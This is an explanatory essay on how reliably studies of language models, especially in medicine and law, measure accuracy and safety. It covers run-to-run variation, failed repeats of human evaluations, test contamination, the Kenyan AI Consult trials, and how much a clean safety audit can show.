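A model can give different answers to the same question even when its settings don't change. At a temperature of 0, a model should always choose the most probable token and so repeat itself exactly. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) tested this by running five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed random seed. A model's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between its best and worst runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of 100 college mathematics questions.

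The cause is probably the way providers run their models, for example by processing several customers' requests together. When the team ran a small Llama model on its own hardware without such shortcuts, the results were identical every time. The models tested are old, but the problem affects anyone who relies on a provider's servers.

Medical studies have found very different levels of consistency when researchers repeat a query. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* describes a study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent. In another study, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent in every case.

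In high-stakes uses, the danger is an error that occurs only some of the time. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models 45 vignettes based on real people's descriptions of their symptoms. Each model chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care ten times for every vignette, at the default temperature of 1. One model, o4-mini-high, gave the right advice in some runs and the wrong advice in others on 20 of the 45 vignettes.

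Only two of the vignettes were emergencies, and every model except GPT-5 recognized both every time. GPT-5 missed one of them in two of ten runs, or in three of ten with its reasoning mode on. A team that tested GPT-5 only once would therefore have had a 70% to 80% chance of not seeing the error.

Combining a model's answers from repeated runs can also hide the problem. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers raised accuracy by four percentage points on average, because the models' mistakes usually overstated the urgency. With GPT-5, however, that rule would always have missed an emergency that the model usually caught.

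### Repeating human evaluations

Rerunning a study in which people scored the answers requires new people to score them. ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in several countries, set out to repeat human evaluations of language-processing systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that the project quickly ran short of studies it could repeat. They found 177 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116, after excluding papers that had no new human evaluation, would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, or needed specialists such as doctors.

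Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers had published enough information for someone else to repeat the study. The team wrote to every paper's authors, and 39% replied, but only 20 could supply enough detail to continue. Those who replied but couldn't help most commonly said that they had left their university, usually after a graduate degree, and nobody had kept the files. A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), checked a random sample of 20 other papers and found that about 5% were repeatable from public information.

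The team then chose six experiments and found flaws in five. Some published figures were wrong and made systems look better or worse than they were. In one experiment, the authors meant to show the answers in random order but didn't. In another, they settled disagreements by choosing a preferred rater instead of averaging. These problems were found only because another team needed the original files, and no reporting checklist would have revealed them.

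The most recent results are in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), which covers eight repeats of six experiments. To compare scores, the team uses a coefficient of variation, CV*, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. For an original score $a$ and a repeat score $b$, on a scale shifted to start at zero, it comes to almost exactly

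$$\text{CV}^* \approx 100 \times \frac{|a-b|}{(a+b)/2}$$

In one experiment, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories on a scale of 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the repeat. After subtracting one from each average so that the scale starts at 0, the CV* is 26. The team considers values up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor.

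| What people judged | Raters | Average CV* | Repeats that ranked the systems in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 1.1 | 1 of 1 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 120 in each repeat | 4.1 | 2 of 2 |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 1 of 1 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 0 of 1 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 2 |
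| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 0 of 1 |

Five of the eight repeats preserved the order of the systems. That is better than an earlier set of five repeats, none of which fully preserved it. However, the experiments differed, and the original authors had helped to prepare the newer ones.

Scores can change in a rerun while the ranking stays the same. In the readability experiment, all three averages fell by more than half a point but stayed in the same order. If a rerun of the hospital study followed the same pattern, ChatGPT could still score higher than the physicians even though the figure of 4.2 changed.

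The factual-error experiment comes closest to checking medical accuracy, and its results reproduced worst. Two people looked for errors in definitions written by three systems. In the original, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the fourfold difference between the best and worst systems disappeared. Language models used as judges ranked the systems in the original order, so Belz and colleagues consider the original more likely to be right. This is a reasonable tiebreaker, but model judges have their own biases.

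The same paper collects 26 comparisons from 2023 to 2025. With CV* cutoffs at exactly 10 and 30, eight were good, 13 medium and five poor. Larger panels did better, with a CV* below 23 in 13 of the 14 comparisons that had at least seven raters. Most medical panels have five raters or fewer.

The two least repeatable experiments asked people to count repetitions in one case and contradicted facts in the other. This raises a problem for the advice that experts should list errors instead of giving marks out of five. The poor repeatability may be partly due to how CV* is calculated, since it divides by the average. If one panel finds 0.2 errors per answer and another finds 0.4, the CV* is about 67, although the panels differ by only one error in every five answers.

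In one of the project's repeats, the conclusion held but the number that matters to users changed. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) repeated a test of software that flags possible omissions and additions in translations. The original annotation program no longer ran, and the repeat was possible only because the program's authors had kept a working copy. Plátek and colleagues also found that the scoring script discarded some ratings when a sentence had several flagged passages, though this affected less than 4% of the data.

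The rerun supported the main conclusion that flags for omissions are more reliable than flags for additions. But only 14.2% of flagged omissions were real, down from 36.3% in the original study. Someone deciding whether to use the software would care more about that figure than about the ranking.

Other repeats came closer to the original results. In *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), three new raters ranked explanations of fact-checks for 40 claims. On average, they ranked the human explanations first and the two systems in the same order as in the original study, although one of the three preferred a system's explanations to the human ones.

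Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can produce different results because of which raters or test items they happened to include. A failed repeat therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either team made a mistake. The project left out studies that needed doctors, so its results don't apply directly to medicine. Doctors may agree more on medical facts than lay people do on style, but their time is expensive, so fewer teams can afford to repeat such studies.

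### Comparing scores between papers

Comparing the scores that different papers report for the same method on the same test is easier than rerunning studies. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) did this for a field that applies machine learning to networks such as molecules, using a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analyzed, at least one method had a score significantly below one that another paper had already published for it.

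Most of the concern is about baselines. Suppose a paper reports a score of 70 for an older method and 80 for the best system, but another paper reports 76 for the same older method. Using 76 removes 60% of the apparent gap. Ritzert found that the better published score closed at least half of the gap to the best system in 38.5% of cases.

Ritzert compared published scores with each other and didn't rerun the methods, so the leaderboard can't show which score is right. Comparing a result with the best of many also exaggerates the problem, because the best score is partly luck. Some of the papers may also have tested the methods differently. Even so, the rates were lower for a group of tests that already had a public leaderboard, perhaps because authors could easily look up how well a baseline should do.

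### Test contamination

Reruns on newer models are especially prone to contamination, where a model's training data included the test questions or answers. A test that was new when the first study used it may have been online for years by the time a developer trains the newer model.

Suppose a share $c$ of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on the others is $a$. Its score is then

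$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If 30% of the questions have leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, an overall score of 80% means its accuracy on the questions it hasn't seen is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 71%. An older model that scored 71% with no leaked questions would be just as good, although its published score would be nine points lower.

Researchers can look for contamination by adding fresh questions and comparing the scores. A lower score on the fresh questions suggests memorization, but only if they are no harder than the old ones, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people. They can also reword the old questions, for example by changing the patient's name and the order of the answers while keeping the medical content. A model that relied on memorization should do worse on the reworded questions, though clumsy rewording could also lower the score.

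A related case shows that a successful rerun doesn't make a test valid. The 2021 review describes a team that rebuilt six systems from a contest on understanding arguments. One score matched exactly, the other five were within 0.036 of the originals, and the ranking was the same. The team then used a corrected version of the test that removed some clues the organizers had accidentally left in the questions. The scores fell sharply, which suggests the systems had relied on those clues.

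Medical researchers try to avoid contamination by using questions that the models are unlikely to have seen. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* based its 30 vignettes on real clinical records. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* tested newer models on archived questions that the source website no longer displays. The second approach protects less well against contamination, because a model may have been trained on the questions while they were public.

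Keeping questions private protects them from contamination but stops outsiders from rerunning the study. A hospital could resolve this by publishing a sample of its questions and running the rest itself on any model that another team wants to test.

### Do old results need repeating if newer models are better?

Authors often argue that their results, if anything, understate how well better models will perform. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* tested summaries of advice on knee injuries and suggests that newer model versions should "maintain or improve upon" the performance it reports.

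Studies that establish a capability floor, meaning that models can do at least this well, often don't need to be rerun on newer models. In *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations*, GPT-4 answered 81.27% of 1,041 questions correctly in 2023 and GPT-4o answered 85.88% in 2024. Contamination could explain some of that gain, but there is little reason to repeat the test just to confirm that a current model would still pass.

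On tasks less like an exam, newer models can do worse than older ones. Kopka and colleagues tested 22 models and found no overall improvement with newer releases. The most accurate was o1-mini, which was right 74% of the time. The much newer GPT-5.2, in its reasoning mode, made 217 errors in 450 answers, an accuracy of 52%. Models released since then may do better, but a later release date alone is not evidence that they do.

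Safety claims are about particular errors, which can become more common even as a model's general ability improves. All but one of GPT-5.2's 217 errors were too cautious, such as sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily. That wastes time and money but is far less dangerous than missing an emergency, which GPT-5 sometimes did when older models had not. Two emergency vignettes are too few to show that GPT-5 was less safe overall, but they do show that a hospital can't assume a new version will catch everything the old one caught.

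Comparisons between models and people can also change with the model version or the prompt. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, GPT-3.5 got 57.1% of 49 exam questions right, slightly below the medical students' 60.2%, while GPT-4 got 87.8%. GPT-3.5 itself scored 81.6% after a second prompt, so the finding that students did at least as well as ChatGPT held only for GPT-3.5's first answers. That rise was probably not just random variation, because 12 wrong answers became right and no right answer became wrong. The second prompt may have helped the model, or the team may have counted only the corrections.

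A finding that a model beats professionals is more likely to hold with a newer model than a comparison between two prompts or methods, provided that the human baseline was fair and the newer model is better at the task. A new model can improve the results of one prompt or method more than the other, as may have happened in the code-summary study.

Rerunning a test on a new model takes fairly little work once the questions and answer key exist. Kopka and colleagues needed two physicians to settle the correct advice for each vignette, but they could reuse those answers for all 22 models. A hospital that keeps its questions, answer key and scoring rules can reuse them before each update, and can add every case that an earlier version got dangerously wrong.

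## From a published result to a claim that a system is ready for use

Even a result that other teams can reproduce supports only the claim the study tested. If a second team repeated the invented hospital study and again found that doctors rated ChatGPT's replies higher than the physicians', the hospital could be more confident about the ratings but would have no new evidence that ChatGPT was ready to help patients.

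Claims about a system need different kinds of evidence, and they get harder to establish from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model knows the material | Questions with settled answers that weren't in its training data |
| It matches experts on vignettes | Blinded ratings of its answers and those of suitable professionals |
| It helps professionals | A randomized comparison of professionals working with and without it |
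| It improves outcomes | A trial that follows patients or clients |
| It is safe at scale | Very large numbers of real uses, with someone looking for rare harms |

Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the next. A model may answer medical questions more accurately than a doctor and still not help, because the doctor ignores it or asks it the wrong question. A system can also succeed in a later row without succeeding in an earlier one. For example, an assistant that only reminds clinicians to check for drug allergies could improve outcomes without matching an expert on any task.

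McKinney and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy for health care. It starts with tests on past data, continues with silent deployment, where the system runs on real cases but nobody sees its output, and ends with randomized comparisons against routine care.

### How much evidence comes from live use

Most published studies stop at the first two claims. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed general-purpose models in mental health care, and *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) did the same for neurology.

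| Field | Studies | Vignettes or simulations | Past records or data | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 66 | 37 (56%) | 22 (33%) | 7 (11%) |
| Neurology | 36 | 13 (36%) | 17 (47%) | 6 (17%) |

A prospective study collects its data as events happen, but it needn't affect anyone's care. The mental health review counts research interviews with a live model as prospective, and one of the six prospective neurology studies tested answers for patient education. The share of studies that tested the last three claims is therefore smaller than the figures in the final column. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature, in which only 0.4% of studies were prospective randomized trials.

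Prospective evidence is missing for some of the most dangerous uses. None of the eight stroke studies in the neurology review was prospective. In one study, GPT-4 was too ready to recommend a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause bleeding in the brain, in 11 of 105 cases. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated all 36 studies at high risk of bias.

The mental health studies also disagree too much for their average to be useful to a clinic that wants to screen its own patients. Across studies of screening and diagnosis, GPT-4 found 83% of the people with a condition on average, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, runs from 2% to 100%.

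### Three studies in Kenya

Overlapping research teams have tested language models in Kenyan primary care in three studies. The first used written cases, the second used ratings of clinicians' notes, and the third was a randomized trial. The second and third tested AI Consult, an assistant developed by Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of the care there. As they fill in a patient's record, AI Consult sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal, with red indicating a critical concern.

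*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 medical graduates on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The graduates, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience, answered by hand in a workshop. Six family physicians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale for accuracy and expert knowledge, the graduates averaged 2.76 and the models between 4.25 and 4.73. The models also scored better on both measures of potential harm.

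The graduates are a weak baseline for experienced clinicians, and the paper's introduction wrongly describes them as nurses and clinical officers. They had also rejected incomplete scenarios before the test, although incomplete information is normal in a clinic. But the team discarded 231 poor or unfinished answers from the graduates before choosing the sample, which probably narrowed the gap between them and the models. The paper concludes that the models may be useful as support tools and need testing with real patients, which is as much as a vignette study can support.

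In early 2025, Penda gave the AI Consult assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares the two groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The abstract gives 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Blinded physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. For the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant.

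The physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the assistant and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write down the answer could appear to have missed it, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where this problem is greatest. Better notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong diagnoses and inappropriate medications.

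The two physicians who scored each visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

The assistant prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits (7.2 per 100), a 12.7% reduction. Clinicians without it must therefore have made a treatment error in about 57% of visits (7.2/0.127). Yet only 4.3% of their patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later said they weren't feeling better. The figure was 3.8% with the assistant, a difference that chance could easily explain, and about 60% of patients in each group didn't answer. Most of the errors in the notes seem to have had no effect that patients noticed within eight days.

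In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and analyzed 9,347. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the clinician was in.

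| | Written cases | Notes study | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Model | Five, including GPT-4.1 and o3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Who made the decisions | The model alone | Clinicians | Clinicians |
| Comparison | 51 medical graduates | Clinicians without the assistant | Clinicians without the assistant |
| What the researchers measured | Quality of written answers | Errors visible in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
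| Main result | Models ahead on nine of 11 qualities | 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The results are compatible. The written cases tested other models, with no clinician deciding whether to take the advice. The notes study and the trial used nearly the same tool in the same network, but Penda pushed clinicians much harder to use it in the notes study. It coached them, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. Before that campaign, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and not statistically significant. The trial added no such incentives.

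The trial confirmed part of the earlier result. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had 1.71 times the odds of a better rating for their treatment plan. The higher-rated plans did not lead to a detectable fall in treatment failure.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI assistance (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two groups, slightly favors the clinicians without AI:

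$$\text{OR} = \frac{102/4591}{94/4560} = 1.08$$

The trial's main analysis gives an adjusted odds ratio for failure of 0.77, which favors AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure with AI to 8% higher odds.

A likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians, not patients, and the clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at each site. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while the Zimmerman clinic contributed 401 without AI and 1,088 with it.

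An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, where failure is rare | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| B, where failure is common | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Both | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with AI because more of the patients in the AI group come from clinic B, where failures are more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

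The trial's analysis gave each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline, which limits the influence of a single clinician with many patients and many failures. This adjustment is standard when a trial randomizes clinicians, so 0.77 is a better estimate of the assistant's effect than 1.08. But the adjusted estimate depends on the statistical model, and the paper doesn't explain why the direction of the effect reversed. Failure rates for both groups at every clinic would let readers check whether the uneven mix of patients accounts for the reversal.

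The paper reports that the estimated effect favored AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the analysis pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

### What the trial leaves open

"No significant difference" is not the same as "no effect". The team planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. An odds ratio of 0.77 would mean a fall from 2.0% to about 1.55%, or roughly five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

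$$n = 1.5 \times \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 0.05 threshold. The 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for similarities among patients of the same clinician. With $p_1$ at 0.020 and $p_2$ at 0.0155, $n$ is about 20,000, so a trial would need about 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as this one analyzed. The team considered extending the trial to measure rarer outcomes such as death and hospitalization, but estimated from simulations that this could take more than 100,000 patients.

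Treatment failure is also an imperfect measure of care. In the notes study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medication was appropriate. The first group may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted. An outcome that depends partly on patients coming back can therefore miss some bad care. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating conditions such as high blood pressure.

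The paper is inconsistent about which patients it analyzed. According to the methods section, the main analysis kept visits that broke the protocol, but the results show that the team dropped 254 of them. The effect on the comparison is probably small because the two groups lost similar numbers (130 with AI and 124 without), but the team dropped more visits than there were treatment failures in the whole analysis (196).

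All of this evidence comes from one private urban network that regularly audits its clinicians. The assistant might help more where care is worse, or less where clinicians keep poor records. A newer model might give better advice, but the advice would help only if clinicians followed it. When the physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, they found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284.

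### Trials of professionals with an AI assistant

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which good advice also did little to help. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with only their usual resources and some with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test why they gained so little.

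Other trials have been more favorable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians performed on patient care tasks. The form of the advice seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians with AI advice did better overall than those without it, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain.

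*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE, a medical system from Google, and another without it. Blinded specialists found clinically significant errors in 14 of the assessments made with AMIE (13.1%) and 26 of those made without it (24.3%). Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it.

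The patients were real, but the cardiologists worked from past records, so nobody received treatment based on the assessments. The study supports the claim that AMIE helped these nine cardiologists with a task well outside their routine work, but it doesn't show that patients would live longer. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably made a clinically significant false statement. They could often get it to correct itself, which suggests that the benefit depends on the user knowing enough to object.

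In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a medical history and writes a report for the specialist, during live care in two Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who had used it also rated communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of five compared with 3.44. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reported that their search, which ended in March 2025, had found no randomized trials of communication.

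The PreA chatbot saved specialists time, even counting the quarter of a minute they spent reading each report. Patients didn't save time, because they first spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the chatbot. Specialists rated PreA's reports far above the usual ones for coordinating care (3.69 compared with 1.73), but the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been better. The trial is good evidence that PreA can shorten consultations in a busy hospital, but it doesn't show whether patients' health improved.

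### Chatbots and the public

A patient who uses a chatbot alone has no professional to catch its mistakes and may not know which details to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of use with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups were each given one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a fourth could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

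When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the comparison group. They were about as accurate as the comparison group in choosing what to do.

A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so people often hadn't told the model enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message left out important details. Participants then failed to tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

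Tests without human participants wouldn't have predicted these results. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the scenario right. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the scores were also too high and only weakly related to the participants' scores.

The participants imagined an illness from a written description. A person in real pain might describe it better or worse, and current models may produce better questions than these three did. But a company should test its chatbot with members of the public before claiming that it helps them, because the model's own score was a very poor guide in this study.

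Results for newer consumer products are also mixed. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergency vignettes. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours in these cases instead of a trip to the emergency department. Its recommendations in borderline cases also shifted significantly when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

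Other researchers dispute how much of this failure is due to the model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test format affects the measured failure rate. If so, 51.6% may be a poor estimate of how often the product would fail a real user in an emergency. The result still gives the company good reason to measure that rate before claiming that the product is safe.

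### Legal research tools

Some companies have advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, a claim the evidence doesn't support. These tools look up legal sources before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested three of them and GPT-4 on more than 200 questions, which they registered in advance so that they couldn't choose them after seeing the answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools tested. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

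The dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source for a statement the source didn't support. A tool could be "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that all its citations link to real cases. Its answers could still include errors such as saying that a judge accepted an argument the judge rejected, which a lawyer would find harder to spot than a made-up case.

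The researchers wrote the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so the tools may do better on everyday work, and the products have probably changed since 2024. The study also tested only the tools' answers, and a lawyer who reads every cited case would catch many of the errors. But this takes time, and saving time is a main reason to buy the tool. A trial of whether these products help lawyers would have to measure both the hours spent and the errors left in the finished documents.

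### What a clean safety record can show

In 2024, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult. They could rate 99 of its responses and found none unsafe. This was a sensible check before wider use, but it can't rule out a fairly high rate of harm. If a share $p$ of all responses is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

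$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 cases, the limit is about 3%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so with one response per visit the limits would be:

| Cases reviewed, none harmful | Highest compatible rate | Harmful responses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40 |

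These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They hold only if the sample resembles future use and reviewers recognize harm. A hundred carefully written test questions are even weaker evidence than a hundred random cases, because real users will ask about things the question writers didn't think of.

In a larger review, physicians assessed 1,000 red alerts during the trial and judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 clearly so. The rates from the two reviews aren't directly comparable, because the reviews covered different versions of AI Consult and red alerts aren't typical responses. But if 1.1% of the first version's responses had been clearly unsafe, an audit of 99 would have had a one-in-three chance of finding none.

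The trial's safety result has the same limit. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,600, or about 250 patients a year at Penda. The paper's abstract calls the assistance "safe", but the trial doesn't establish equal safety, as the paper's discussion warns.

A system can also fail patients when the model's advice is good. The notes study describes an infant with low oxygen who later died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, so a test of the model's answers alone would have counted this case as a success. But the case occurred early in the rollout, when the software didn't display red alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

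### Deploying before the trials finish

If only very large studies can detect rare harms, somebody has to use a system before its safety is certain. One approach is to start with low-risk decisions and reduce supervision gradually. Utah began a pilot of this kind on October 5, 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical products. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it and reviews each of the next 400 afterwards. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

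There is a good case for this approach. Most mistakes with acne creams are reversible, and waiting hurts people who can't easily see a doctor. Trials are also slow compared with how fast the technology changes. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results came out 11 months later, when much newer models were available.

Live use can also reveal problems that no benchmark would. When Penda gave AI Consult to half of its clinicians, so many requests arrived at once that the advice often came too late to be useful. Its engineers rewrote the software to respond in less than three seconds on average.

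Physician review may not be enough to show that a system is ready for use. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error would be compatible with an error rate of 3%, and 500 with a rate of 0.6%. If physicians later reviewed 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, they would see an error in fewer than one week in five. A physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

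A pilot without a comparison group can't show that the system is better than the care it replaces. Patients' acne may improve, but some cases would have improved anyway. By the time better evidence arrives, patients and companies may depend on the service, which would make it harder to withdraw. Success with acne creams would also be very weak evidence that the system would work for antidepressants or insulin.

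Early deployment can produce good evidence, which answers the strongest objection to it. Penda needed a period of testing and training to introduce its assistant, so it used that period to compare randomly chosen clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't. A state could do the same by offering the AI service to a random half of the people who apply and an ordinary appointment to the rest, then comparing the two groups' skin and side effects after three months. It should also decide in advance how many serious errors would lead it to restore full supervision, since that decision gets harder once the service is popular.
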